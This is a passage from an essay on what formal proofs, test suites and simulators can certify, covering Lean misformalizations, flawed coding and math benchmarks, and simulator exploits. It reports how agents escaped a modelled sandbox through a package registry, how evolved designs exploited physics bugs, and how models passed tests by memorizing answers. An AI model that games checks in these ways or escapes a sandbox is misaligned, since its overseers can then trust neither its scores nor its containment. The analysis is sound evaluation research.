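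Formalization would not have prevented the best-known embarrassment over Erdős problems, because a theorem statement doesn't include whether the problem was already solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had instead found published papers that Bloom didn't know about.

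### OpenAI's October catalogue

The same question arose in research mathematics when OpenAI published ten results in August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file in the release lists the twelve main formal statements, so a reader can check the translation without reading the 249 pages of mathematics. The file marks the statements as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had compared them with the claims. SiliconANGLE noted that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed and that a mathematician still had to confirm that each statement matched the open problem.

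On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger catalogue of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Many have Lean formalizations. Kang and Kim examined the repository on 9 October and found 719 manuscripts and a catalogue of formalizations whose review status is listed there as unchecked.

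The number had fallen because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel would normally catch a sign error in a proof, but not a wrong hypothesis if the proof was valid for the hypothesis as written.

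Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from the repository that about 42% of the catalogue's main results had a Lean formalization by late November, so most had not been checked even by Lean's kernel. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worries mainly about the majority without a Lean proof, some of which he thinks will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The arguments for the 42% are probably sound, but their formal statements may not match the manuscripts.

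The manuscripts are sometimes a poor guide to what the formal statements should be. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

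One of the catalogue's most prominent claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, no longer depends on its own formalization, because it follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, which now has a certified Lean proof. For the other results, people still need to check that the formal statements match the intended claims.

### Can a program test whether a statement is faithful?

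A program can test a formal statement for some symptoms of misformalization, and the simplest tests use only the kernel.

An author can check hypotheses for contradictions by finding an example that satisfies all of them. The trainer in the carries example would have failed this check immediately because she could not have named any c that satisfied them. An author can also check whether a statement is false by trying to prove its negation or having a program search for counterexamples.

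Another method is to check that the formal statement implies simpler facts that the intended claim is known to imply. If the trainer tries to apply her theorem to a column with a carry of 1, she has to show that 1 < 1 and gets stuck. The published solution to the FormalMath problem mentions that 1 belongs to N. Anyone who tried to prove this in Lean would have discovered that it is false in the formal version, and then found the faulty subtraction.

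Two people can also formalize the same claim separately and prove their versions equivalent. The kernel checks the proof, so a slip by one of them will usually show up. This could be done for a ProofNet theorem about "perfect" sets. The original version spells out the definition by hand, because Mathlib didn't have one yet, and a later version uses Mathlib's. A mathematician would use the two interchangeably, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they agree. The proof would not reveal the mistake if both people had misunderstood "perfect" in the same way.

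None of these tests involves the informal text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to check against it, and measured how reliable the models were. All but one of the models date from the second half of 2025.

The easier task was to judge whether a warning from one of the static checkers was real. On 55 warnings that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.3% of the time, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two percentage points lower. DeepSeek-V3 dismissed no genuine fault but was right only 68.5% of the time, because it accepted many false alarms as real.

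The harder task was to compare an informal problem with its Lean version. The researchers collected 92 problems, many with faults that users had already reported, and asked about each of six types of error separately, for 552 judgments in total. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it flagged were real, and its overall accuracy was 54.6%.

These figures imply that about 15% of the judgments involved a real fault and that the model raised a false alarm on about half of the others. An alarm is therefore only weak evidence of a fault, but the absence of one is more informative because it lowers the probability of that fault from about 15% to 3%. For this reason, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend such models as a first screen, with people making the final decision.

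Performance also depended on the type of error. The researchers measured it with F1, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On wrong definitions, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.54. On translation errors, such as a goal with a different meaning, they scored only 0.18 and 0.15. Newer models may well do better. But even with a low error rate on known faults, a language model that compares two texts would still be a learned judge rather than a checker, because it is uncertain what the model has learned.

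### Does the fallible supervisor return?

The checker was supposed to replace a person whose judgments are sometimes wrong, but if a person has to certify that the formal statement is the intended one, the process still seems to depend on such judgments.

Kang and Kim think that only people who read the definitions can settle whether those definitions match what mathematicians mean. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, accepts this and divides the labour so that the verifier checks the answer and a human checks the question. He suspects that people may not be able to hand over the decision about what to ask. It is hard to see how the human check could be avoided in principle, because a proof checker cannot compare a statement with an intention that nobody has formalized, and once somebody formalizes it, the question of whether they did so correctly comes up again.

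Human supervisors also make mistakes when they read formal statements, even when they are looking for errors and the statement is only a few lines long. ProofNet contains an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The task is to find a subspace that meets the null space of T only at zero and has the same image under T as the whole of V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as a fault because they consider the hypothesis essential. But the result holds in any dimension. By the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace has a complement, and any complement of the null space solves the exercise. The auditors' mistake is harmless, since the Lean statement is true and more general than the original.

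Readers may also skip the check because they assume somebody else has done it. OpenAI's model settled a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and that he would need time to digest the argument. This is a reasonable first reaction from a busy expert, but if every expert reacts this way, nobody compares the formal statement with the original problem.

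The first good reply to these objections is that statements can be much shorter than their proofs. Reading twelve statements is less work than refereeing 249 pages, and Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, while its proof takes 13 million lines. A short statement can still be deceptive, because its meaning depends on definitions that depend on further definitions. The Riemann Hypothesis is short in Lean only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function.

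Settling the statement before anyone looks for a proof also helps, because nobody can then adjust it to fit the proof that turns up. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* contrasts repairing a proof, which leaves the theorem unchanged, with repairing a bug in ordinary software, which often changes what the program is meant to do. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers works this way. People review each problem before it joins the benchmark, and comparator then checks the solutions automatically. The safeguard may be missing from parts of OpenAI's catalogue. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at the company, had posed some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, there was no earlier question to compare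 those statements with.

Finally, a statement can be tested, and many people can read it. Anyone who doubts the point about Axler's exercise can try to prove the Lean version and have the kernel check the proof. Mathlib's definitions are tested this way constantly. If the definition of the zeta function were wrong, each new theorem about it would be likely to fail or to be suspiciously easy to prove. But extra readers help less when they tend to make the same mistakes. People often forget that 0 is a natural number, and a second reader may well forget it too, just as a second judge may drop the third carry.

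So the supervisor is still needed, but her job is much smaller. She only has to judge whether a short text means what she wanted to ask, rather than judge an argument that may be beyond her, and she can use the kernel to test her reading. How much this helps varies. The Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was written before its proof, and experts had vetted it. A statement in an unchecked file, built on definitions written for a single manuscript that specialists can't follow, has almost none of these protections, even though the kernel checks its proof just as reliably.

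## Test suites: what passing a finite set of tests shows

A test suite for addition checks only the pairs of numbers it lists, while a theorem can cover every pair. Even a suite with no mistakes is therefore a weak specification. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in a machine at his university. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform hardly any of them in its lifetime, but its users needed it to get every one right because nobody could tell in advance which ones would come up.

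*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark is a slight exaggeration, because someone can test every input to a program like a four-digit adder.

### Three tests and two programs

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number. She tests it on 3, 0 and −2 and expects 3, 0 and 2. Both of these programs pass:

```
def plain(x):
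    return -x if x < 0 else x

def table(x):
    return {3: 3, 0: 0, -2: 2}.get(x, 0)
```

The first program, `plain`, correctly changes the sign of negative numbers and leaves the others alone. The second, `table`, looks x up in a list of three entries and returns 0 for everything else. Both pass the three tests. Testing −5 would distinguish them, since `plain` returns 5 and `table` returns 0, but a table with one more entry would pass that test too. A lookup table can be built to pass any finite list of tests, because "this program is right on every input" is a Π1 claim and each test checks a single case.

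Most people would correctly choose `plain`, but they would be judging by the code, since the test results are identical. Dijkstra reached a similar conclusion about the multiplier. A tester who treats it as a black box can only sample its behaviour, so a convincing argument that it is correct has to use its internal structure.

### How much random tests rule out

Sampling can still support a weaker claim, that the program seldom fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction q of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − q, so the program passes all of them with probability

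(1 − q)ⁿ.

To exclude failure rates of 0.001 or more at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests, n, that a program with failure rate q = 0.001 would pass them all at most 5% of the time. This requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 tests. For small q, the number needed is about 3/q.

| Random tests, all passed | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
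|---|---|
| 3 | 63% or more |
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 764 | 0.4% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| 3 million | 0.0001% or more |

The 95% is not the probability that the program is good, which also depends on what share of programs from the same source are faulty. If 100 of 1,000 programs never fail and the other 900 fail on exactly one input in a thousand, all 100 good programs and about 45 of the faulty ones will pass 2,995 random tests. About 31% of the programs that pass are therefore faulty.

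The parts of a large system need much lower failure rates than those of a small one. Dijkstra notes that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like pᴺ. With 1,000 components and p = 0.999, that is about 37%.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The tester draws the inputs at random, and with the same frequencies as in real use.
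- The expected outputs are right.
- Nobody wrote the program around the tests.

`table` violates the last of these. Suppose the function will receive whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, each equally often. Then `table` is wrong on 1,998 of the 2,001 possible inputs. It would pass three tests drawn at random, without regard to the program, with probability (3/2001)³, or about three in a billion. But its author copied the answers from the tests, so it was certain to pass. The formula assumes a fixed program and randomly drawn tests, so it does not apply to a program written from the tests.

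The assumption about random inputs can fail even when everyone is honest. Java's standard absolute-value function for 32-bit integers returns a negative number for exactly one input, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart is one more than the largest number the format can hold. A tester drawing inputs uniformly at random would need about 13 billion tests for a 95% chance of hitting that input.

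Random tests are good at finding common errors, though. In about 13.6% of random four-digit sums, each of the last three columns produces a carry, and a program that drops the third carry gets all of these wrong. It has less than a 5% chance of passing 21 random tests, provided the person who wrote the expected sums didn't make the same mistake.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides the correct output for a test input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They collected 694 publications on oracles and related subjects, but judged that researchers had made much less progress on automating oracles than on generating test inputs. A computer can easily generate a million inputs, but a person or program must then determine the correct output for each one.

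Elaine Weyuker argued in 1982 that some programs are "non-testable" because they have no oracle (a way to tell whether the output is correct), or none that anyone could use in practice. The obvious cases are programs that people write to find an answer they don't know.

Barr and colleagues point out that, except in the most trivial cases, nobody has an oracle that always gives the right answer. Sometimes a tester can take expected outputs from a formal specification or an earlier version of the program. Testers can also recognize some faults, such as crashes, without a specification. When none of this is enough, they have to rely on a person who knows what the program is for.

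A test suite can reintroduce a fallible supervisor through its oracle, the method for deciding whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recommends treating every oracle as a useful but fallible heuristic. Researchers have measured both false acceptances and false rejections in the test suites they use to score language models.

### Wrong programs that pass

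HumanEval is a collection of 164 short Python tasks, with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) investigated how many of the solutions that passed these tests were correct. Their system, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to write about thirty difficult inputs for each task, then altered these automatically, for instance by deleting an item from a list or adding one to a number, until there was an average of 764.1 tests per task. A model's program failed if its output differed from that of a reference solution.

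GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two smaller models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT now scored higher. In one typical error, on a task that asks for the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order, ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep them in order. The original tests happened not to expose this.

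Which tests were used mattered more than how many. Liu and colleagues also selected about 16 tests per task from the full collection, partly by keeping those that had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set, close to its score on the full one.

EvalPlus is now mostly of historical interest, because HumanEval is easy for recent models. For larger programs, many researchers have used SWE-bench, which takes its problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the changed program passes the tests that the developers added with their own fix, along with older tests of features that should still work. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed selection of 500 problems.

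Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, all from the top thirty systems. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. In one problem, a correct patch had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

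Other audits have found similar gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a plotting library that mishandled missing values in either of two columns. The test removed values from both columns together, so a patch that handled only that case passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case in which the developers had tested the function they changed but not another function that relied on its output. A patch that left the second function broken passed every test.

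The developers wrote each test to confirm that their own fix worked, and it did. They had no reason to think about every other patch that someone might submit years later.

The 19.8% is an estimate, since the stronger tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write them, then checked by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests. Even with the 53 problems excluded, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%. Estimates also vary with the tests used. *UTBoost* (2025) had found 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified to be wrong, but Yu and colleagues report that UTBoost's extra tests reject only 105 of their 11,041 patches. The patches came from different systems, which may explain part of the gap. Any count of false acceptances includes only the errors that the added tests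 can catch.

### Right programs that fail

An auditor has to look at failures to find false rejections. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

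| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | A test imports a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| The tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The developers' fix dealt with three issues, and the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

These 138 problems are not a random sample, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are already 16% of the 500, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may include more. All 500 had passed an earlier review for exactly these faults, in which three experts examined each problem.

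OpenAI's models had lost points on these tests, so the company had some interest in finding fault with them. But the examples it published are easy to check, and its next audit led it to withdraw its own advice. In February it had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. In July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how it arrived at that figure. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task separately, and this review found 249 (34.1%). Most of the difference came from tests that check too little and so accept wrong solutions, which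 the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the filter could have missed faults there.

The best pass rate on the same 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. A model can pass a broken task when the tests are too weak, or when it guesses or remembers a detail missing from the description.

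### Wrong answers in the answer key

A test's oracle, its source of correct answers, can be wrong even when the test is a single comparison. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organization. Most answers are numbers or formulas. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks it. This check leaves little room for error, but it relies completely on the question and the stored answer being correct.

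According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share was higher after human review. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

Some errors were in public problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how a reader found that the first public example problem made no sense as written. The problem's author agreed that a formula in it was nonsense, and Epoch fixed it. Apparently nobody had reported the error before.

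Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This is expected if the faulty problems had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The errors therefore did only modest harm to comparisons between models. Training a model on the old answer key would have done more harm, because it would have rewarded the model for agreeing with the experts' mistakes on the faulty problems, as hypothesis S requires.

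HumanEval's oracle had the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in its reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, was missing a pair of brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month. None of the original tests included such a date. If Liu and colleagues had kept this solution as their oracle, a correct program would have failed a test for accepting 31 December 1999, but they first rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

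### Testing properties instead of outputs

In property-based testing, the tester writes a condition that every output should satisfy, so she doesn't have to work out any expected outputs. A tool then generates random inputs and checks the condition on each. For the absolute value of x, she could require that the result is never negative and is either x or −x. `table` fails almost immediately, because it returns 0 for 7.

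These two properties determine the answer completely, but weaker ones may not. If she had required only that the result is never negative and is the same for x and −x, a program that always returns 0 would have passed. Similarly, a tester who doesn't trust anyone's arithmetic might check that a + b and b + a give the same result, as they do in correct addition. But the supervisor's method always passes this check, because she drops the same carry whichever number comes first.

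An old bookkeeper's trick, casting out nines, works much better. Dividing 1867 and 3275 by 9 leaves remainders of 4 and 8. These add up to 12, which leaves 3, so the right answer must also leave 3. The correct sum, 5142, does, but 4142 leaves 2. A missing 1,000 always changes the remainder, so this check catches the dropped carry without anyone knowing the correct sum. It would miss 5412, because swapping two digits never changes the remainder.

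Property-based testing reduces the oracle problem, but the tester still has to choose properties that exclude the wrong answers she cares about, and the tool has to generate inputs that expose the faults. She must also specify which inputs are valid. Liu and colleagues added these specifications to 83 HumanEval tasks, because two correct programs may behave differently on an input that neither was meant to handle.

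### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. The tester makes small changes to a correct program, each producing a faulty version called a mutant, and counts how many mutants the tests catch.

In `plain`, she could change `x < 0` to `x > 0`. The test on 3 catches this mutant, which returns −3. If she changes the condition to `x < -1`, the mutant still passes all three tests, although it returns −1 for −1. She can catch it by adding a test on −1. If she changes the condition to `x <= 0`, no test can catch the mutant, because 0 and −0 are the same whole number and the program is still correct.

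Yu and colleagues used this method on a larger scale. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write tests to reject them. Adding tests for code that the existing ones never ran had strengthened the tests for 198 of the 500 problems. Adding the tests written to reject wrong patches raised the total to 251, so running a line of code is evidently not enough to reveal that it does the wrong thing.

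Someone has to decide which mutants are wrong, and Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on it, so the method again depends on a learned judge. Mutation testing also assumes that the planted faults resemble the ones real authors introduce. That is plausible for a programmer who is trying to write correct code and makes a mistake, but no single small edit turns `plain` into `table`. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) more directly scores a test suite on how well it separates correct patches from incorrect ones. Its results will carry over to new patches only if those patches fail in similar ways.

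### Keeping the tests hidden

Held-out tests, which the program's author doesn't see, are the natural remedy for `table`, whose author needed to know the inputs. If the tester draws fresh inputs after the program is finished, the program can't depend on them, and the confidence calculation applies again.

The tests have to stay hidden, however, and each result reveals something about them. Suppose someone submits twenty programs to the same 2,995 hidden tests and keeps any that passes them all. If each program fails on a different 0.1% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, compared with 5% for a single program. Agents in training may make far more than twenty attempts.

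Tests can also leak through training data. The model can't see SWE-bench's tests, but the problems come from public code that many AI developers train on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

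That problem had an unfair test, which a leak made passable. A programmer who had never seen the official fix would probably have failed it, even with a good patch. Hiding the tests therefore makes it more important that the description includes everything they require, and someone who knows what the program is for still has to check that it does.

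## Simulators and verified software: does the model match the world?

A test suite runs the program people will use. A simulator often can't test the real wing or robot, which may not exist yet. The simulator's score applies to the real wing only if the wing behaves like the simulator's model of it. A proof about a program has the same limitation, because it applies to a mathematical description of how the program runs.

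Both cases rest on an assumption that the model fits the world, and this is the last of the four places where a verdict can fail. Kang and Kim use "schema" for the definitions that connect a model's symbols to real things. For a sandbox, the schema fixes which channels of the real system count as inputs and which events count as an escape. Before the July 2026 escape, OpenAI's testers had treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests from the server. Kang and Kim point out that a proof that the modelled sandbox was safe would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

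### Solving the equations and choosing them

Suppose a programmer wants to know how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres. She assumes its speed grows by 9.81 metres per second every second. The exact solution is √(2 × 20 / 9.81), or about 2.02 seconds.

Her program instead works in steps. In each step it moves the ball at the speed it had when the step began, then increases the speed, and it stops once the ball has fallen at least 20 metres. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the program returns 2.03 seconds. With steps of a whole second, the ball falls 0 metres in the first step, 9.81 in the second and 19.62 in the third, so the program returns 3 seconds.

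In engineering, verification means checking that the code solves its equations accurately enough, and the one-second version fails that test. Validation means checking that the equations describe the real target. These equations leave out air resistance, which hardly matters for a steel ball, but a table-tennis ball would take about 2.9 seconds.

If the programmer has only a table-tennis ball and a stopwatch, the crude program will look much better than the accurate one, because its two errors nearly cancel for drops from some heights. From 100 metres, however, the crude program returns 6 seconds, and the ball would take about 12.

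She can separate the two errors because her equation has an exact solution. Pronskikh, of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, writes about complex simulations. When one fails, its users may be unable to tell whether to blame a coding error or an unsuitable model, which is Duhem's problem again. Babuška and Oden (2006) are more optimistic about verifying code. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, they argue that engineers can do this with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions.

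### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the classic argument that nobody can fully validate such a model. At the time, governments were using computer models to decide, for instance, whether nuclear waste would be safe underground, and modellers were calling them verified or validated.

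Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can demonstrate a claim conclusively only in a closed system, where they have established every component independently. Formal logic is closed in this sense, but a model of groundwater isn't. The model requires a value for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists measure this in only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's cells, and their instruments introduce further assumptions.

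A failed prediction therefore raises Duhem's problem. If the prediction succeeds, models with different assumptions might have succeeded too, or two errors might have cancelled, as they did for the table-tennis ball. Concluding that the model is correct because its output matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Modellers usually adjust the uncertain inputs until the output fits past records. Some hold back part of the data to test the model afterwards. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model typically does badly on the held-back data, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test becomes part of the fitting. Hidden software tests lose their value in a similar way when someone keeps resubmitting. Even a model that fits all past records may fail later, because small errors can grow over long periods and natural conditions change.

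Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and that more numerous and varied observations make serious flaws less likely. They also say that no general claim about the natural world can be certain, so their argument gives no special reason to distrust simulators. The argument matters most for predictions that nobody can check in time, such as whether a waste repository will leak thousands of years from now, and less for a wing, which engineers can build and fly.

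Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, replies that modellers can test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but shouldn't try to confirm the model itself. They usually know from the outset that it is false, because they have deliberately simplified it. On one of her definitions, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who used it that way would very likely achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who the users are, their method and their circumstances.

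One of her examples is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. The model would be adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it in their normal work, would very likely be right about whether the water at certain places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The same model could be useless for predicting the climate. Similarly, the programmer's equation is adequate for timing a steel ball's fall over 20 metres to the nearest tenth of a second, even though it isn't a true description of falling objects.

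Engineers can meet Parker's standard, which is an advantage. It still requires inferring from tried cases to untried ones, because "very likely" covers uses that haven't happened yet. It also means that a simulator validated for one purpose may need new evidence for another. For example, a designer who only wants to know which of two wings is better needs less from a simulator than one who wants to know whether either will hold.

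### Finding the faulty part

When a simulation disagrees with observations, someone still has to find the cause. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, for global climate models. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains their reasons and then disputes them.

A climate model contains sub-models of such things as clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. These interact throughout the run, so no one can split the output into separate results and inspect them one at a time. Modellers also build each new part to work well with the existing ones, sometimes using a kludge, an inelegant fix that improves the model's overall performance for reasons nobody fully understands. Later parts then depend on the kludge.

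Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that scientists can't tell how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. This is a strong form of confirmation holism, the view that evidence bears only on a system as a whole. They cited a large comparison of atmospheric models, begun in 1989, in which scientists had hoped to trace the models' errors to particular components but mostly had to postpone doing so.

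O'Loughlin answers with errors that scientists did trace. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high after its developers gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that its cloud-producing components were the main cause. In another case, scientists compared fifteen models and found that some implied that ocean heat was flowing the wrong way across much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected the models' clouds, and when they recalculated the flow using observations of how clouds affect radiation, the direction was correct.

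He suggests that the comparison Lenhard and Winsberg cited was hard for a different reason. It involved 31 modelling groups whose models differed in many ways at once, and what each group knew about its own model mostly stayed within the group. A single team, by contrast, can change one thing in its model at a time.

A defender of holism could reply that the cloud components were at fault only in combination with everything else. O'Loughlin points out that this reply would work against any diagnosis, which would make it pointless to look at the record of actual comparisons. He is right that the record counts against the strong claim. But the scientists in both his cases began looking because something was visibly wrong. When two faults cancel out, the output looks right, so nobody has a reason to run the model 300 times.

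### Aircraft, twitching creatures and a leaky floor

Search algorithms can find simulator faults that the developers never noticed. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the ones that score best and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what such algorithms have produced, including several designs that scored well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

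In the late 1990s Robert Feldt evolved systems for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier, with low mechanical stress as one of the goals. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. They received perfect scores for braking that would have wrecked a real aircraft. Some of the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 moved by twitching. Each twitch added a small numerical error, and the errors accumulated until the creatures were travelling at impossible speeds. In a later project, creatures pushed parts of their bodies into the floor between two time steps, before the simulator could detect the collision. The simulator then forced those parts back out, which gave the creatures free energy.

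All of these are failures of verification, because the intended equations were reasonable but the code did not solve them correctly for these unusual designs. More careful testing of the usual kind might not have helped. Programmers often check a simulator against cases with exact solutions, and Oreskes and colleagues note that agreement in those cases does not establish agreement outside the range tested. Someone testing a landing simulator would not normally try a force too large for the computer to store.

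Other creatures that Sims selected for speed grew tall and simply fell over. The physics was correct, but the scoring rule was at fault because it rewarded speed when he wanted locomotion.

### How far simulated robots are from real ones

Robot researchers now measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same control software in both. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, did this with a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. He simulated his own room and arm, with 138 household objects, and scored tasks such as placing a flower pot next to a bottle opener. He then ran five policies (programs that choose the robot's movements) in the simulation and on the physical arm. None of the policies had been trained on real data from his setup.

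The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm. There are 120 possible orders, so this is unlikely to be luck. But the simulation overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

Whether that matters depends on the purpose, as Parker would expect. Someone choosing the best policy needs only the ranking. But if someone uses the simulator as a checker with a 60% threshold, a new policy that just passes could succeed on the real arm between 29% and 51% of the time, assuming its gap falls in the same range.

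The gap between simulated and real scores varies in direction as well as size, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score wouldn't correct it. In *GSWorld* (2025) and *X2Real* (2026), policies trained on real data did worse in simulation than in the real world.

| Policy and task | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| *GSWorld*, first policy, average of four tasks | 41% | 50% |
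| *GSWorld*, second policy, average of four tasks | 43.5% | 55% |
| *X2Real*, first task | 80% | 100% |
| *X2Real*, placing glasses on a wooden shelf | 0% | 70% |

A likely explanation is that policies do best in the surroundings they were trained in. If so, a simulator would tend to falsely accept policies trained in simulation and falsely reject policies trained on real robots. The last row is an extreme false rejection. *X2Real* found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general handling tasks, but adding tasks that require precision lowered it to 0.74.

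A simulator can also predict task success well but safety violations poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four settings, both in simulation and on a real robot. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for safety violation rates was only 0.09. The simulator was still useful for discovering what could go wrong, though not for estimating how often it would. One policy, for example, opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real robot.

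A simulator that agrees well with real results in one laboratory may not do so in another. Hickok cites a study of five policies, with 1,115 real trials, in which the established simulator SIMPLER agreed only weakly with the real ranking, although earlier work had shown it could rank real policies.

### What testers found in proved programs

One might expect a proof about a program to fit the world better than a simulation does, because a program has no air resistance for a model to leave out. Testers have looked for faults in several programs that came with machine-checked proofs.

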